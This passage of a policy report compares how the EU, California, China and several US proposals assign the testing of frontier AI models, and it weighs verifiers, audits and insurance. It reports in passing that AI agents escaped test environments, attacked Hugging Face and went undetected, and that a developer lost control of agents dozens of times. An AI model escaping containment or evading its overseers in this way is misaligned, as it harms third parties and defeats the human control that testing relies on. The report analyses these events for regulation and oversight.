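The Act contains almost no detail on how to carry out these duties. A developer may run the evaluation with its own staff or hire someone else. Legislators left the details to a Code of Practice because the technology was so new. The AI Office appointed independent experts to chair the drafting, and nearly a thousand participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments commented on successive drafts. Companies had plenty of influence over the code, but neither they nor officials wrote it. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI researchers, led the work on technical measures for reducing risk. The final text appeared in July 2025, and the Commission and the member states approved it soon afterwards.

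The code's chapter on safety covers evaluations in more depth than the Act. It calls for rigorous, state-of-the-art methods and enough elicitation to match what a realistic attacker could achieve. Developers can choose among question sets, practical tasks, attempts to break the safeguards, and studies of uplift. The code does not specify which tasks to use or what score is too high. As in most of the frameworks that CSIS compared, developers divide risks into tiers and propose which ones are acceptable, with an explanation that the AI Office can challenge.

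The drafters argued most about outside evaluators. Industry complained that a requirement to use them went beyond the Act, while Bengio insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The final code requires outside evaluators unless a developer's new model is similar to one already considered safe, or the developer cannot find evaluators with adequate expertise. The second exception is understandable, since qualified evaluators may not exist, but it means that the newest and strangest dangers, which few people know how to test for, could go without outside scrutiny.

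The code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several others signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined. Companies that do not sign have the same duties under the Act but must show in another way that they meet them. Under the Act, developers may rely on the code until the Commission recognises a harmonised standard for general-purpose models. The European standards bodies are still working on standards for high-risk uses of AI, so for now the code serves most of the functions of a formal standard.

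The duties applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to test it, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At the start of December 2026, the Commission had held these powers for four months, which is too short a time to judge how hard the AI Office will press a developer whose tests it considers weak.

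### California: rules the developers write for themselves

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, works mainly through disclosure. A legislative analysis for the California Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch". Each large frontier developer must publish a framework explaining how it identifies, assesses and mitigates catastrophic risks. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, the framework must also cover how the developer takes account of national and international standards, protects the weights of unreleased models, and governs its internal use of frontier models. Developers must also publish transparency reports and report critical incidents to the state, and they may not retaliate against whistleblowers.

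The state does not approve the framework or supply the tests. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to publish a framework, makes false statements about its risks, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework. A company's promises thus become enforceable once it publishes them. A developer that makes precise and demanding promises therefore takes on more legal risk than one that makes vague ones, which gives developers a reason to be vague. Requiring a minimum level of detail would weaken that incentive, but the state would have to write the requirement.

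The first accusation under the law came within weeks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) covers a complaint about the release of GPT-5.3-Codex and OpenAI's rejection of that complaint. If a court had to decide whether a developer had followed its framework, it would have to interpret the company's own words, because the law sets no separate test for the model.

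In July 2025, legislators amended California's SB 53 to require developers to hire an outside evaluator, but they removed the requirement before the final vote. Developers now only have to disclose whether they used one. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has a similar design but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and lacks SB 53's protection for whistleblowers. Illinois went further with S.B. 315, which requires third-party evaluation.

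A year after SB 53 passed, Scott Singer and colleagues defended its approach in the Carnegie Endowment's report *Trust but Verify* (November 2026). Companies hold much of the expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies check their claims. This gives the state evidence for later laws without locking in methods that may soon be out of date. But the report says California still needs to develop more capable evaluators and assessors, make sure that developers report enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that can fully automate AI research. How well the approach works will also depend on basic choices, such as how detailed the frameworks should be and which companies the law should cover.

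So far, the "trust" half of that bargain is much further along than the verification half. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes two further laws on auditors. One creates a voluntary class of auditors with state credentials, and the other creates a compulsory register of AI auditors from 2029. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up work on these laws and to recommend, by 16 November, whether to make independent verification compulsory. As Moses points out, California still has no substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

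### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two general laws in its caption, neither written for AI. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The public nuisance law lets officials act against conduct that interferes with rights shared by a whole community. California alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and endangered the public by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

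SB 53 fit at least some of this poorly, because its definition of catastrophic risk begins at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, which is alarming, but the known harm was far below that threshold. An older law against deceptive business practices has no such minimum.

Xinhua reports that the state wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If a court treated 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the penalties would total only $400,000, though a court could count violations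 differently and reach a much larger figure. An order changing how OpenAI runs its tests would probably matter more to the company than the money.

The gap between the two counts is serious if California can prove it. SB 53 relies on developers to tell the state what went wrong, so Singer and colleagues' worry about incident reports is easier to understand if a leading developer kept two-thirds of such incidents out of public view. But the public count doesn't show what OpenAI told officials privately, and not every loss of control in a test meets a legal definition of an incident.

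OpenAI objects that California's suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), a company spokesperson points to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since July, and to its stronger safeguards. The objection has some force, because rivals' systems also broke out during tests. It also supports a common standard, since a court order would bind only OpenAI.

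The suit shows what happens when a government enforces safety without having written a testing standard. In its complaint, the state criticises OpenAI for removing safeguards from models during experiments. Yet testers often need to remove safeguards to find out what a model can do, so a court that treated this as misconduct in itself would discourage good testing. The state's stronger allegation is that OpenAI ran these models in a "flawed and exploitable" environment and missed signs that agents had escaped. A judge may now have to decide how well a developer should isolate a model that can hack, without an agreed rule on containment. The ruling would come after the harm and would depend on the facts of one case.

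### China: a test with a pass mark

China regulates public-facing AI services before they launch. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which include most public chatbots, must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The provider tests the service itself or hires someone to do so, then submits the results to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Officials can question the model themselves before accepting the filing. The rules do not cover models that a company uses only internally, however capable they are.

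China's detailed requirements come from TC260, the technical committee that writes its national cybersecurity standards. The government directs the committee's work, but its members come from companies, universities and state institutes. In February 2024 it published basic security requirements for generative AI services, and a national standard based on them took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document specifies test sizes and pass rates, which the European and Californian rules do not. A provider must have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk and test the model on at least 1,000 of them. At least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer.

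Providers therefore know fairly well what they have to do and can compare their results. But the test mostly measures the content of a model's answers, and its first category of risk is content that violates "core socialist values". It would provide little evidence of whether an agent could break into a bank. The same pass mark also wouldn't suit more dangerous abilities. The regulator may tolerate a chatbot that gives unacceptable answers to one political question in ten, but if a model gives useful help with one in ten requests about making a pathogen, an attacker can get that help by asking repeatedly.

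### How much the laws leave to companies

The three systems differ most in how far they specify the test:

| | European Union | California (SB 53) | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses the test tasks | The developer, guided by a negotiated code | The developer | The provider, within categories set by TC260 |
| Who sets the pass mark | The developer, subject to challenge by the AI Office | The developer | TC260 |
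| Who tests besides the company | Outside evaluators under the code, with exceptions; the Commission if it chooses | Nobody, unless the developer invites them | Officials, during the filing process |
| What the state can do | Fine the developer, or restrict or withdraw the model | Seek penalties for broken promises, false statements or missing reports | Refuse the filing and so block a public launch |

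Europe and California hold developers accountable for their testing but don't specify which tests a frontier model must pass. China does, but mainly for content, where questions are comparatively easy to write and answers easy to mark. None of the three requires a detailed test with a numerical limit for hacking or biological weapons, so existing laws provide little direct evidence on whether governments would write such tests well.

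If legislators left the details to companies because the science was immature, as CSIS says of the EU, they accepted part of the case for company leadership. In New York and California, however, the duty to use outside evaluators was dropped amid industry opposition, which suggests that companies can influence a public rule much as they would a private one. Supporters of government standards tend to worry about capture in industry bodies, but they also need to explain how they would prevent it in legislatures. Publishing drafts and recording who asked for each change would help, because outsiders could at least see when a requirement was removed.

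### Slowness

Governments are slower than the companies they regulate. Sexton concedes that frontier models appear every few months, while agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act, or even decades if Congress drafts the rules too strictly. California was quicker but still not fast. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, the legislature waited for an expert report and passed a weaker bill, SB 53, a year after the veto. The law took effect in January 2026. New California laws normally take effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators vote to treat them as urgent.

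A legislature can avoid much of this delay by putting only the lasting parts into the statute. It could enact the duty to test, the right of access and the penalties, then tell a technical office to revise the tasks several times a year. The EU has done something similar with its Act and its code. Anderljung and colleagues also wanted standards that could change rapidly, and warned that regulators might do harm by moving too slowly or by overregulating.

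Delays do more harm when a model cannot launch until officials have finished testing it. An understaffed office could hold up a harmless model for months, during which users would lose its benefits and a competitor elsewhere might pull ahead. A deadline would help, but the developer would have a reason to stall if the model could go on sale once the deadline passed, and the office would have little reason to hurry if the model still had to wait. A reasonable compromise would start the countdown only after the developer had supplied everything the testers needed, and would allow officials one extension if they named a danger.

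### Political interference

A government that can block a dangerous model can also block one made by a company it dislikes. Sexton asks whether officials would have treated an OpenAI model the same way they treated Fable 5, given the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. He accepts that giving CAISI the power to stop releases would concentrate authority in the executive branch, and that a future president could abuse it. Private auditors would not remove this danger, because under the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would license them, the Secretary of Commerce would still have the final power to suspend a model.

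A further problem, raised by China's system, is that a test's content can be political even if officials apply it fairly. An American administration could likewise add questions about bias or patriotism to a test that at first covered only hacking and pathogens. The best protection is probably a narrow statute that lists the dangers the office may test for and requires it to publish its thresholds in advance. A court could then check the office's decisions against those rules. Officials could still misuse the classified parts of a test, where fewer people could catch them.

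Letting companies set the standards doesn't prevent political interference either. The government stopped Fable 5 while testing was voluntary and no statutory threshold existed. Officials would keep their other powers even if they could not write the standards.

### Conflicting national rules

A developer that sells worldwide has to satisfy many governments. CSIS found that the American and European frameworks share the basic steps of publishing a safety framework, assessing risks and reducing them, but differ over which models and harms to cover. Even the deadlines for reporting incidents differ. Under the EU code, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. California normally allows 15 days, or one day if someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury.

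Differences in testing would be more burdensome than differences in paperwork. The EU's concern with manipulation and fundamental rights calls for evaluations that American laws do not require, and a company may decide to skip a market or release there later. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (Lidiard et al., June 2026) covers frontier models that reached those markets late or not at all. Privacy law, competition law and a shortage of computing power can also delay a launch, so a late release does not prove that a safety test was the cause.

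The United States has the same problem internally. An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the administration wants a federal law that would override them. CSIS would prefer Congress to build on what the states have learned. A federal standard would spare developers from following several state laws, but if it overrode those laws without adding requirements, companies would again set their own tests.

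Governments could also agree on how to measure an ability without agreeing on how much of it to allow. Several regulators could accept the results of one well-run test of a model's hacking ability, and more cautious countries could set lower limits. The developer would run the expensive test only once. This would work best for hacking and for chemical and biological weapons, which almost every government fears. It would not work for the political content of chatbots, because Chinese officials may want a model to withhold an answer that a European user has a right to receive.

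## The case for dividing the work between private bodies and the state

People who want to divide the work agree with supporters of company standards that officials understand frontier models less well than the people who build them, and that test methods fixed in a statute soon go out of date. They also agree with supporters of government standards that a company shouldn't decide whether its own model is safe enough. So they would divide the four powers (writing the standard, running the test, checking the tester and deciding what follows from the result) among different bodies. Private specialists would do most of the technical work, and a public authority would supervise them.

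The main versions differ in how much they leave to that authority. In some, the authority does little more than license private verifiers, while in others it can stop a developer from using its own model. All of them need people outside the company who can test a frontier model well, which is hard however the work is divided. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) predicts that outside assessment will reduce conflicts of interest, but calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what assessors want to measure.

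### Regulatory markets and private governance

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls her version of this division "regulatory markets". As AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes it, the government decides which safety outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators, and every developer must buy oversight from one of them. Later proposals usually call these private bodies independent verification organisations, or IVOs.

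For the cyberattack test, the government might require that a released model not enable a novice to break into a well-defended network. One verifier might check this with capture-the-flag puzzles, while another might build a copy of a hospital's network and pay novices to attack it. Either could change its tasks the following month without asking a legislature, and the government could withdraw the licence of a verifier whose methods proved poor.

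Dean Ball, of the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, proposes a voluntary scheme that he calls "private governance" and compares to bank supervision. A private body authorised by the government would verify that participating developers met a heightened standard of care. In return, they would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users caused by misusing their models. That protection would probably not have helped OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, since no user was misusing the agents. But it could leave the victim of a user's cyberattack with nobody to sue who could pay damages, even if the verifier had made a mistake.

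Both schemes require the government to tell a good verifier from a bad one. Catastrophes are too rare for it to do this by counting them. Suppose a careful verifier's clients together have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a careless verifier's clients have a 1% chance. Over ten years, the careful verifier has a 99% chance of a clean record, and the careless one has a 90% chance. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore give the government very little evidence of a tenfold difference in risk.

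Officials would therefore have to judge the verifiers' methods, which takes some of the expertise the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary. They would need less expertise than if they designed the tests themselves, because finding a flaw in someone else's test is easier than inventing a good one. Reports of near misses would also help them, since agents escape from test environments far more often than they cause disasters.

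### Connecticut, Virginia and California

Connecticut has gone further with this idea than any other state. Its legislature passed a broad AI bill, SB 5, by 32 votes to 4 in the Senate and 131 to 17 in the House, according to *The Framework Newsletter 05.12.2026* (Settra, 2026). The law sets up a multi-year pilot that lets the state's consumer-protection department approve up to five verifiers. As AI Frontiers explains, a certificate from one of them would help a company in court but would not fully protect it from liability.

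California's SB 813, which Fathom supported, would have let a private organisation accredited by the state attorney general set standards. A developer that met them could have earned protection from tort liability in civil suits for harm. The bill failed in the 2026 session. Virginia has only told a state commission to study the idea.

Connecticut's approach seems safer while nobody knows how good the verifiers are. A court there can still hear evidence that a verifier missed an obvious danger, whereas a full shield could make the verifier's mistake final. But developers have less reason to pay for a certificate that may not protect them. If few companies join the pilot, this may be why.

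### The FRONTIER Act

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). It grew out of a June draft, the Great American AI Act. Under that draft, CAISI's director would have licensed the verifiers, according to *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (DLA Piper, 2026). The July bill would give that job to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

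The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three groups of developers, each with all the duties of the group before it:

- A *frontier developer* has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
- A *large frontier developer* has also had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. It must publish a safety framework and hire an outsider every year to audit whether it follows it.
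- A *very large frontier developer* has had revenues above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must retain a licensed verifier.

The under secretary could raise these thresholds but not lower them. That is a weakness, because better training methods let developers build equally capable models with less computing power. If a dangerous model could be trained with only half of 10²⁶ operations, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it.

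Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the verifier examines all of a developer's risk management, including its internal use of models. Officials set minimum requirements, but each verifier proposes its own benchmarks and methods when it applies for a licence. The developer must give the verifier unredacted records and access to staff and systems. At least every six months, the verifier reports to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, which makes it harder for the developer to get a bad finding softened before officials see it. The developer then has two weeks to say how it will address any faults, and the verifier has another week to say whether that is enough. The public gets a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

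If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it cannot stop the model itself but must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary may then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a fresh finding. The developer can demand a hearing, where the secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. This process would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, which would answer much of Sexton's complaint about officials who block models without a systematic evaluation.

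The bill is less specific about what counts as passing. A verifier judges whether a developer has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose one verifier expects a model to bring $50 billion in benefits and sees a 1% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. Another verifier puts the chance at 10%, gets an expected loss of $100 billion and fails the model. No current test can measure that probability precisely enough to show which verifier is right. Verifiers must also decide how to weigh deaths against cheaper software, a judgement that supporters of government standards want to leave to the government. The under secretary could limit verifiers' discretion by regulation, but the bill itself gives these private organisations a great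 deal.

Fathom likes this arrangement because it sets one public standard and lets competing verifiers improve their methods. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, the auditing institute where Brundage works, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date, though she still wanted changes. OpenAI's support is more surprising, since it would have to pay for the audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported on 15 September 2026 that the company supported parts of the bill, the first time it had backed a federal requirement for outside assessment.

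OpenAI may also like that the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers over catastrophic risk, audits and incident reports. Its sponsors were targeting laws such as California's SB 53 and Illinois's S.B. 315. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to these limits on states and to the lack of a whistleblower channel. Some in the industry object to the audits instead. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about the "aggressive auditing regime" in the June draft.

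Erin Houchin, one of the bill's sponsors, pointed to that week's news of an AI system that had broken out of its developer's test environment. The bill would have helped officials learn of such an event, because it counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt, and normally requires a report within 72 hours.

In early September the bill was still pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If it passed, officials would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Once the first suitable licence was issued, very large developers would have up to a year to hire a verifier. The whole process could take 18 months or more, about as long as the SAFE AI Act's delay.

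### Hassabis's standards body

The FRONTIER Act relies on competing verifiers, but nine days before the bill was introduced, Demis Hassabis proposed a single body that the United States would initiate and the industry would pay for. Independent experts would run held-out tests, which developers cannot see in advance and so cannot train their models to pass. According to Nguyen and colleagues, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first. Once the process had proved effective, models would have to pass before release in the United States.

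A single body can test every company's models in the same way, and developers cannot look for a more lenient one. But if it chose poor tests, there would be no competing body to expose them. Hassabis modelled his proposed body on FINRA, which the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises, so a public authority would check its work. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was involved in developing. The plan for the Standards Authority for Frontier AI so far includes the industry's role but not federal supervision.

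Thirty days before release is also late to find out that a model is dangerous, because its developer may have been using it internally for months. Helen Toner's middle position, with its regular assessments of models inside each company, would catch the danger sooner. The FRONTIER Act would do part of this. Large developers would normally send the government a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, roughly the interval Toner suggests, but the developers would write the summaries themselves.

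Nguyen and colleagues, two of whom previously held senior AI posts at the National Security Agency and NIST, think a body like Hassabis's could work if all the money for defining "safe" comes from neutral sources outside the industry. They say companies could fund the shared testing tools through MLCommons, an engineering group that develops AI benchmarks. To run the evaluations, they suggest pairing RAND, a research institute with experience of classified work, with a civil-rights group such as the Center for Democracy and Technology.

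The plan would also have each developer promise funding and access to its models in a single agreement lasting several years, so that it could not quietly withdraw either. A small group with security clearance would tell the testers about real threats but would not write the tests. The testers would need strong security, since early access to every leading model would make them a prime target for spies.

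Separating the money in this way is a good idea, but companies that pay for the tools may still influence what is easy to measure. If the shared equipment runs hacking puzzles well and realistic attacks badly, the people writing the standard will be tempted to ask for puzzles. Neutral funding is also hard to find. Nguyen and colleagues rule out the industry as a donor without naming an alternative, and the obvious candidates are taxpayers, whose representatives may interfere, and foundations, whose donors may hold shares in AI companies.

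### Audits of the whole company

Brundage and colleagues would have private auditors examine a developer's security, staff decisions and internal use of AI as well as its models. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can speak mainly about a particular system. At the higher levels the auditor takes less for granted and looks at more of the company:

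- AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a minimum for frontier AI generally.
- AAL-2 needs more non-public information and looks at risks across the company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- AAL-3 was not yet technically or organisationally feasible when the paper appeared in January 2026.
- AAL-4 was not feasible either. At this level an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

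An auditor may need to interview staff and see a model's internal workings, how the company trained it and used its computing power, and the records of the company's safety decisions. To protect secrets, a company could show the most sensitive material to a few auditors on its own premises. Audit findings would expire when the facts behind them changed. If a developer gave an audited model a new tool, for example, an earlier finding about its hacking ability might no longer hold.

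The levels also help in judging the other proposals. If AAL-4 cannot yet be achieved, a verifier licensed under the FRONTIER Act could not honestly promise officials that a developer had hidden nothing important. It could report what it had seen, and the bill requires it to describe any limits on its access, but a certificate marked only "pass" would omit this information.

An audit of this kind has no automatic consequence. Customers, investors, insurers and regulators would read it and decide what to do, which leaves the last of the four powers spread very thinly. The proposals compare as follows:

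| | Who writes the standard | Who tests | Who checks the tester | Who acts on the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regulatory markets | The state sets outcomes; private verifiers choose methods | Private verifiers | The state, through licences | Verifiers, by refusing a certificate |
| FRONTIER Act | Congress sets the aim, officials the minimum rules, verifiers the methods | The developer, with a verifier assessing its work | The under secretary | The Secretary of Commerce |
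| Hassabis's body | The body | The body's experts | A federal supervisor | Nobody at first; later a failure would block US release |
| Brundage and colleagues | Private bodies, with final government approval | Private auditors | A private "auditor of auditors" | Whoever relies on the audit |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Specialists paid with neutral money | Public-interest institutions | Left open | Left open |

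### Who pays the certifier

Under most verifier proposals, the developer chooses and pays the organisation that certifies it. AI Frontiers calls this a key design flaw, because a verifier that sets high standards may lose the customer. Competition is supposed to produce better verifiers, but a developer in a hurry may prefer one that offers a quick pass.

The small number of customers makes this worse. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors say it targets only a handful of companies. A verifier with two clients could lose half its income by failing one of them. It might be able to keep both without doing anything dishonest, by choosing a slightly easier test, accepting a plausible explanation for a strange result, or recommending a fix where a stricter verifier would have called the risk unacceptable.

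The bill has some protection against this. Officials must write rules on conflicts of interest, and they must revoke a verifier's licence if the models it verified turn out to have inadequate protection, unless the verifier had warned of the problem and recommended an adequate fix. The under secretary can also order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings. Congress's audit office would report every year on whether the verifiers were independent. The bill forbids developers to make payment for the annual compliance audit depend on the result, but it does not explicitly extend this ban to the verifier's assessment. The ban also would not stop a developer from hiring someone else the next year.

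Ordering repeat assessments is probably the best of these safeguards, because it can expose a lenient verifier before anyone gets hurt. Revoking a licence is a weaker threat if it happens only after a catastrophe. The bill also protects licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed. Victims could sue only over death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection of this kind, few organisations would become verifiers, since one lawsuit could bankrupt them. But with it, a verifier that is merely careless would risk little more than its licence.

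Brundage and colleagues accept that it is a problem for auditors to be paid by the companies they audit. They want auditors to disclose financial ties, use standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and wait before moving between audit firms and AI companies. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

Developers could pay into a common fund, and the under secretary could assign verifiers and pay them from it. The industry would still bear the cost, but a developer could no longer dismiss a strict verifier. Verifiers might then try to please the official who assigns the work, which would bring back the danger of political interference. That seems a smaller risk than letting developers choose their verifiers, if the official has to publish the reasons for each assignment.

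### Insurance instead of certificates

AI Frontiers' essay, which the Institute for Law and AI also published, instead proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer also takes the developer's money, but it has to pay when it misjudges the risk. It would decide what to test and how, perhaps hiring specialists, and use the results to adjust the premium or refuse cover. Insurance regulators would check that it could pay claims.

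Suppose a law required an AI developer to carry $20 billion of insurance, and an insurer saw a 1% chance each year of having to pay it all. The insurer's expected payout would be $200 million a year, and it would charge more than that. If better containment halved the chance, the expected payout would fall by $100 million a year. If the insurer passed on that saving, the developer would have a reason to buy any such containment that cost less. The government would not need to specify the containment. The Institute for Law and AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) makes a similar point about liability in general, which "scales automatically with the risk" and leaves the choice of precautions to companies, who often know the cheapest ones.

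Insurers can only price harm that a court would make the developer pay for. Insurance would therefore work poorly alongside Ball's scheme or SB 813, which would reduce what developers owe. If a certificate protected a developer from lawsuits over users' cyberattacks, the developer's insurer would have little reason to care how well the model could hack. A legislature that wanted insurers to do the testing would have to keep liability strong.

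Insurers may also find cheaper ways to save money than making models safer. An employee of an AI insurance company, writing on the Institute for Law and AI's blog, asks whether insurers will spread good safety practices or "merely shield their policyholders from liability with legal maneuvering". Keeping an embarrassing test result out of court might save an insurer as much as fixing the fault, without making the public any safer.

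Insurers don't yet have the data to price ordinary losses, such as a coding agent deleting a customer's files, but pricing should become easier as claims accumulate. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends a national database of AI incidents, modelled on the one that collects aviation safety reports. It also supports licensing verifiers, so an insurer could rely on a verifier's report much as a lender relies on a surveyor's.

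Rare catastrophes are much harder to insure. An insurer who put the yearly chance of that $20 billion loss at 0.1% would expect to pay $20 million a year, a tenth of the earlier figure. Ten years without a claim would do little to show which estimate was better. The losses could also arrive together, because a flaw in a widely used model could harm thousands of users on the same day. By contrast, houses in different cities rarely burn down on the same night, so an insurer can use most owners' premiums to pay for a few fires.

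Limited cover also weakens an insurer's incentive to prevent the worst disasters. An insurer providing $20 billion of cover would pay the same for a disaster that did $20 billion of damage as for one that did $1 trillion, so it would have no financial reason to favor precautions against the larger one. Raising the required cover would help only up to the amount insurers could pay.

CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a federal backstop for losses too large for private insurers, similar to the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on compensation for nuclear accidents. Victims would be more likely to get paid. But if the government covered the largest losses without charging developers for the risk, insurers would stop pricing the dangers that most worry supporters of frontier testing.

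Catastrophe bonds could bring in more private money. As AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* explains, a developer would set up a separate legal entity to sell the bonds and hold the investors' money in safe assets. The developer would pay the investors regular interest, much like an insurance premium. If a defined catastrophe occurred, some or all of the investors' money would go towards covering the losses. Regulators could require licensed developers to hold a minimum amount of this cover.

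Because the money is already set aside, nobody has to worry that the insurer will go bankrupt. The interest rate would also give the public an estimate of the danger, made by investors with money at stake. That estimate might be poor, since investors have no more history to go on than insurers do. To tell a 0.1% chance of disaster from a 1% chance, either group would need good tests of the model and of the developer's safeguards.

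## How frontier models are tested today

An insurer pricing the risk of a frontier model would probably start with its system card, the test report the developer publishes with the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September model runs to more than 200 pages, and the company ran most of the tests itself. The card covers one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and has safeguards that block dangerous work in biology and hacking. Claude Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted organisations. The card reports results from set tasks, exercises in which people use the model, attacks on its safeguards, and checks on its behaviour. An insurer would also want to know how well the company protects the model's weights, which no test of the model can show.

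### Ability tests on set tasks

The cheapest tests give a model a fixed list of problems. Testers write the tasks, decide which tools the model may use, run it several times, and compare its score with those of experts, novices or earlier models. A program can mark short answers. For longer answers, the AI Security Institute has used AI graders that follow a specialist's marking guide, after checking the graders' marks against human marks.

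Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 two long virology tasks on planning how to acquire a pathogen. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87, and Anthropic treats any score above 0.80 as notable. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions with images, the model scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. Another test measured whether the model could design DNA that evades the safety screening at companies that make DNA to order. The model met all the criteria for one pathogen out of ten, while even Anthropic's lower threshold for concern requires meeting them for all ten. Anthropic plans to drop this test, partly because the automatic marking may reject designs that would work and accept others that wouldn't.

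Small changes in procedure can reverse a ranking. Anthropic recently updated the Virology Capabilities Test to suit newer models. Claude Opus 5 scored higher than Claude Mythos 5 on the old version (0.59 to 0.56), but lower on the new one (0.55 to 0.59). Anthropic reasonably doesn't consider such small gaps meaningful. But if a law had set a limit of 0.57, only Opus 5 would have exceeded it on the old version, and only Mythos 5 on the new one.

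The hacking tests in the card include finding and exploiting flaws in real software, such as the Firefox browser. Mythos 5.1 did much better than Opus 5 on almost all of these tests. Officials can tell from these results that the danger is growing, but not whether a particular hospital or bank could withstand an attack that used the model.

Developers also test whether a model can do AI research, because such a model would speed up the arrival of more dangerous ones. METR gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, an unpublished machine-learning problem with five key insights. The model rediscovered four, and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, found two. METR estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to come up with, build and test the same ideas.

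These tests are becoming too easy to measure the limits of the most capable models. Before Mythos 5's release in June, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's ability. Outside evaluations can also depend heavily on the company's evidence. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on what it knew of earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also ran a few tests of its own.

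### How elicitation changes a result

If a model completes a task, it has the ability. If it fails, the testers may simply not have drawn the ability out.

The model in the earlier example succeeds in 5% of attempts but has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in fifty. If the task is breaking into a practice network, two testers can honestly report different results. A tester who allows one attempt will report that the model usually fails, and one who allows fifty will report that it nearly always gets in.

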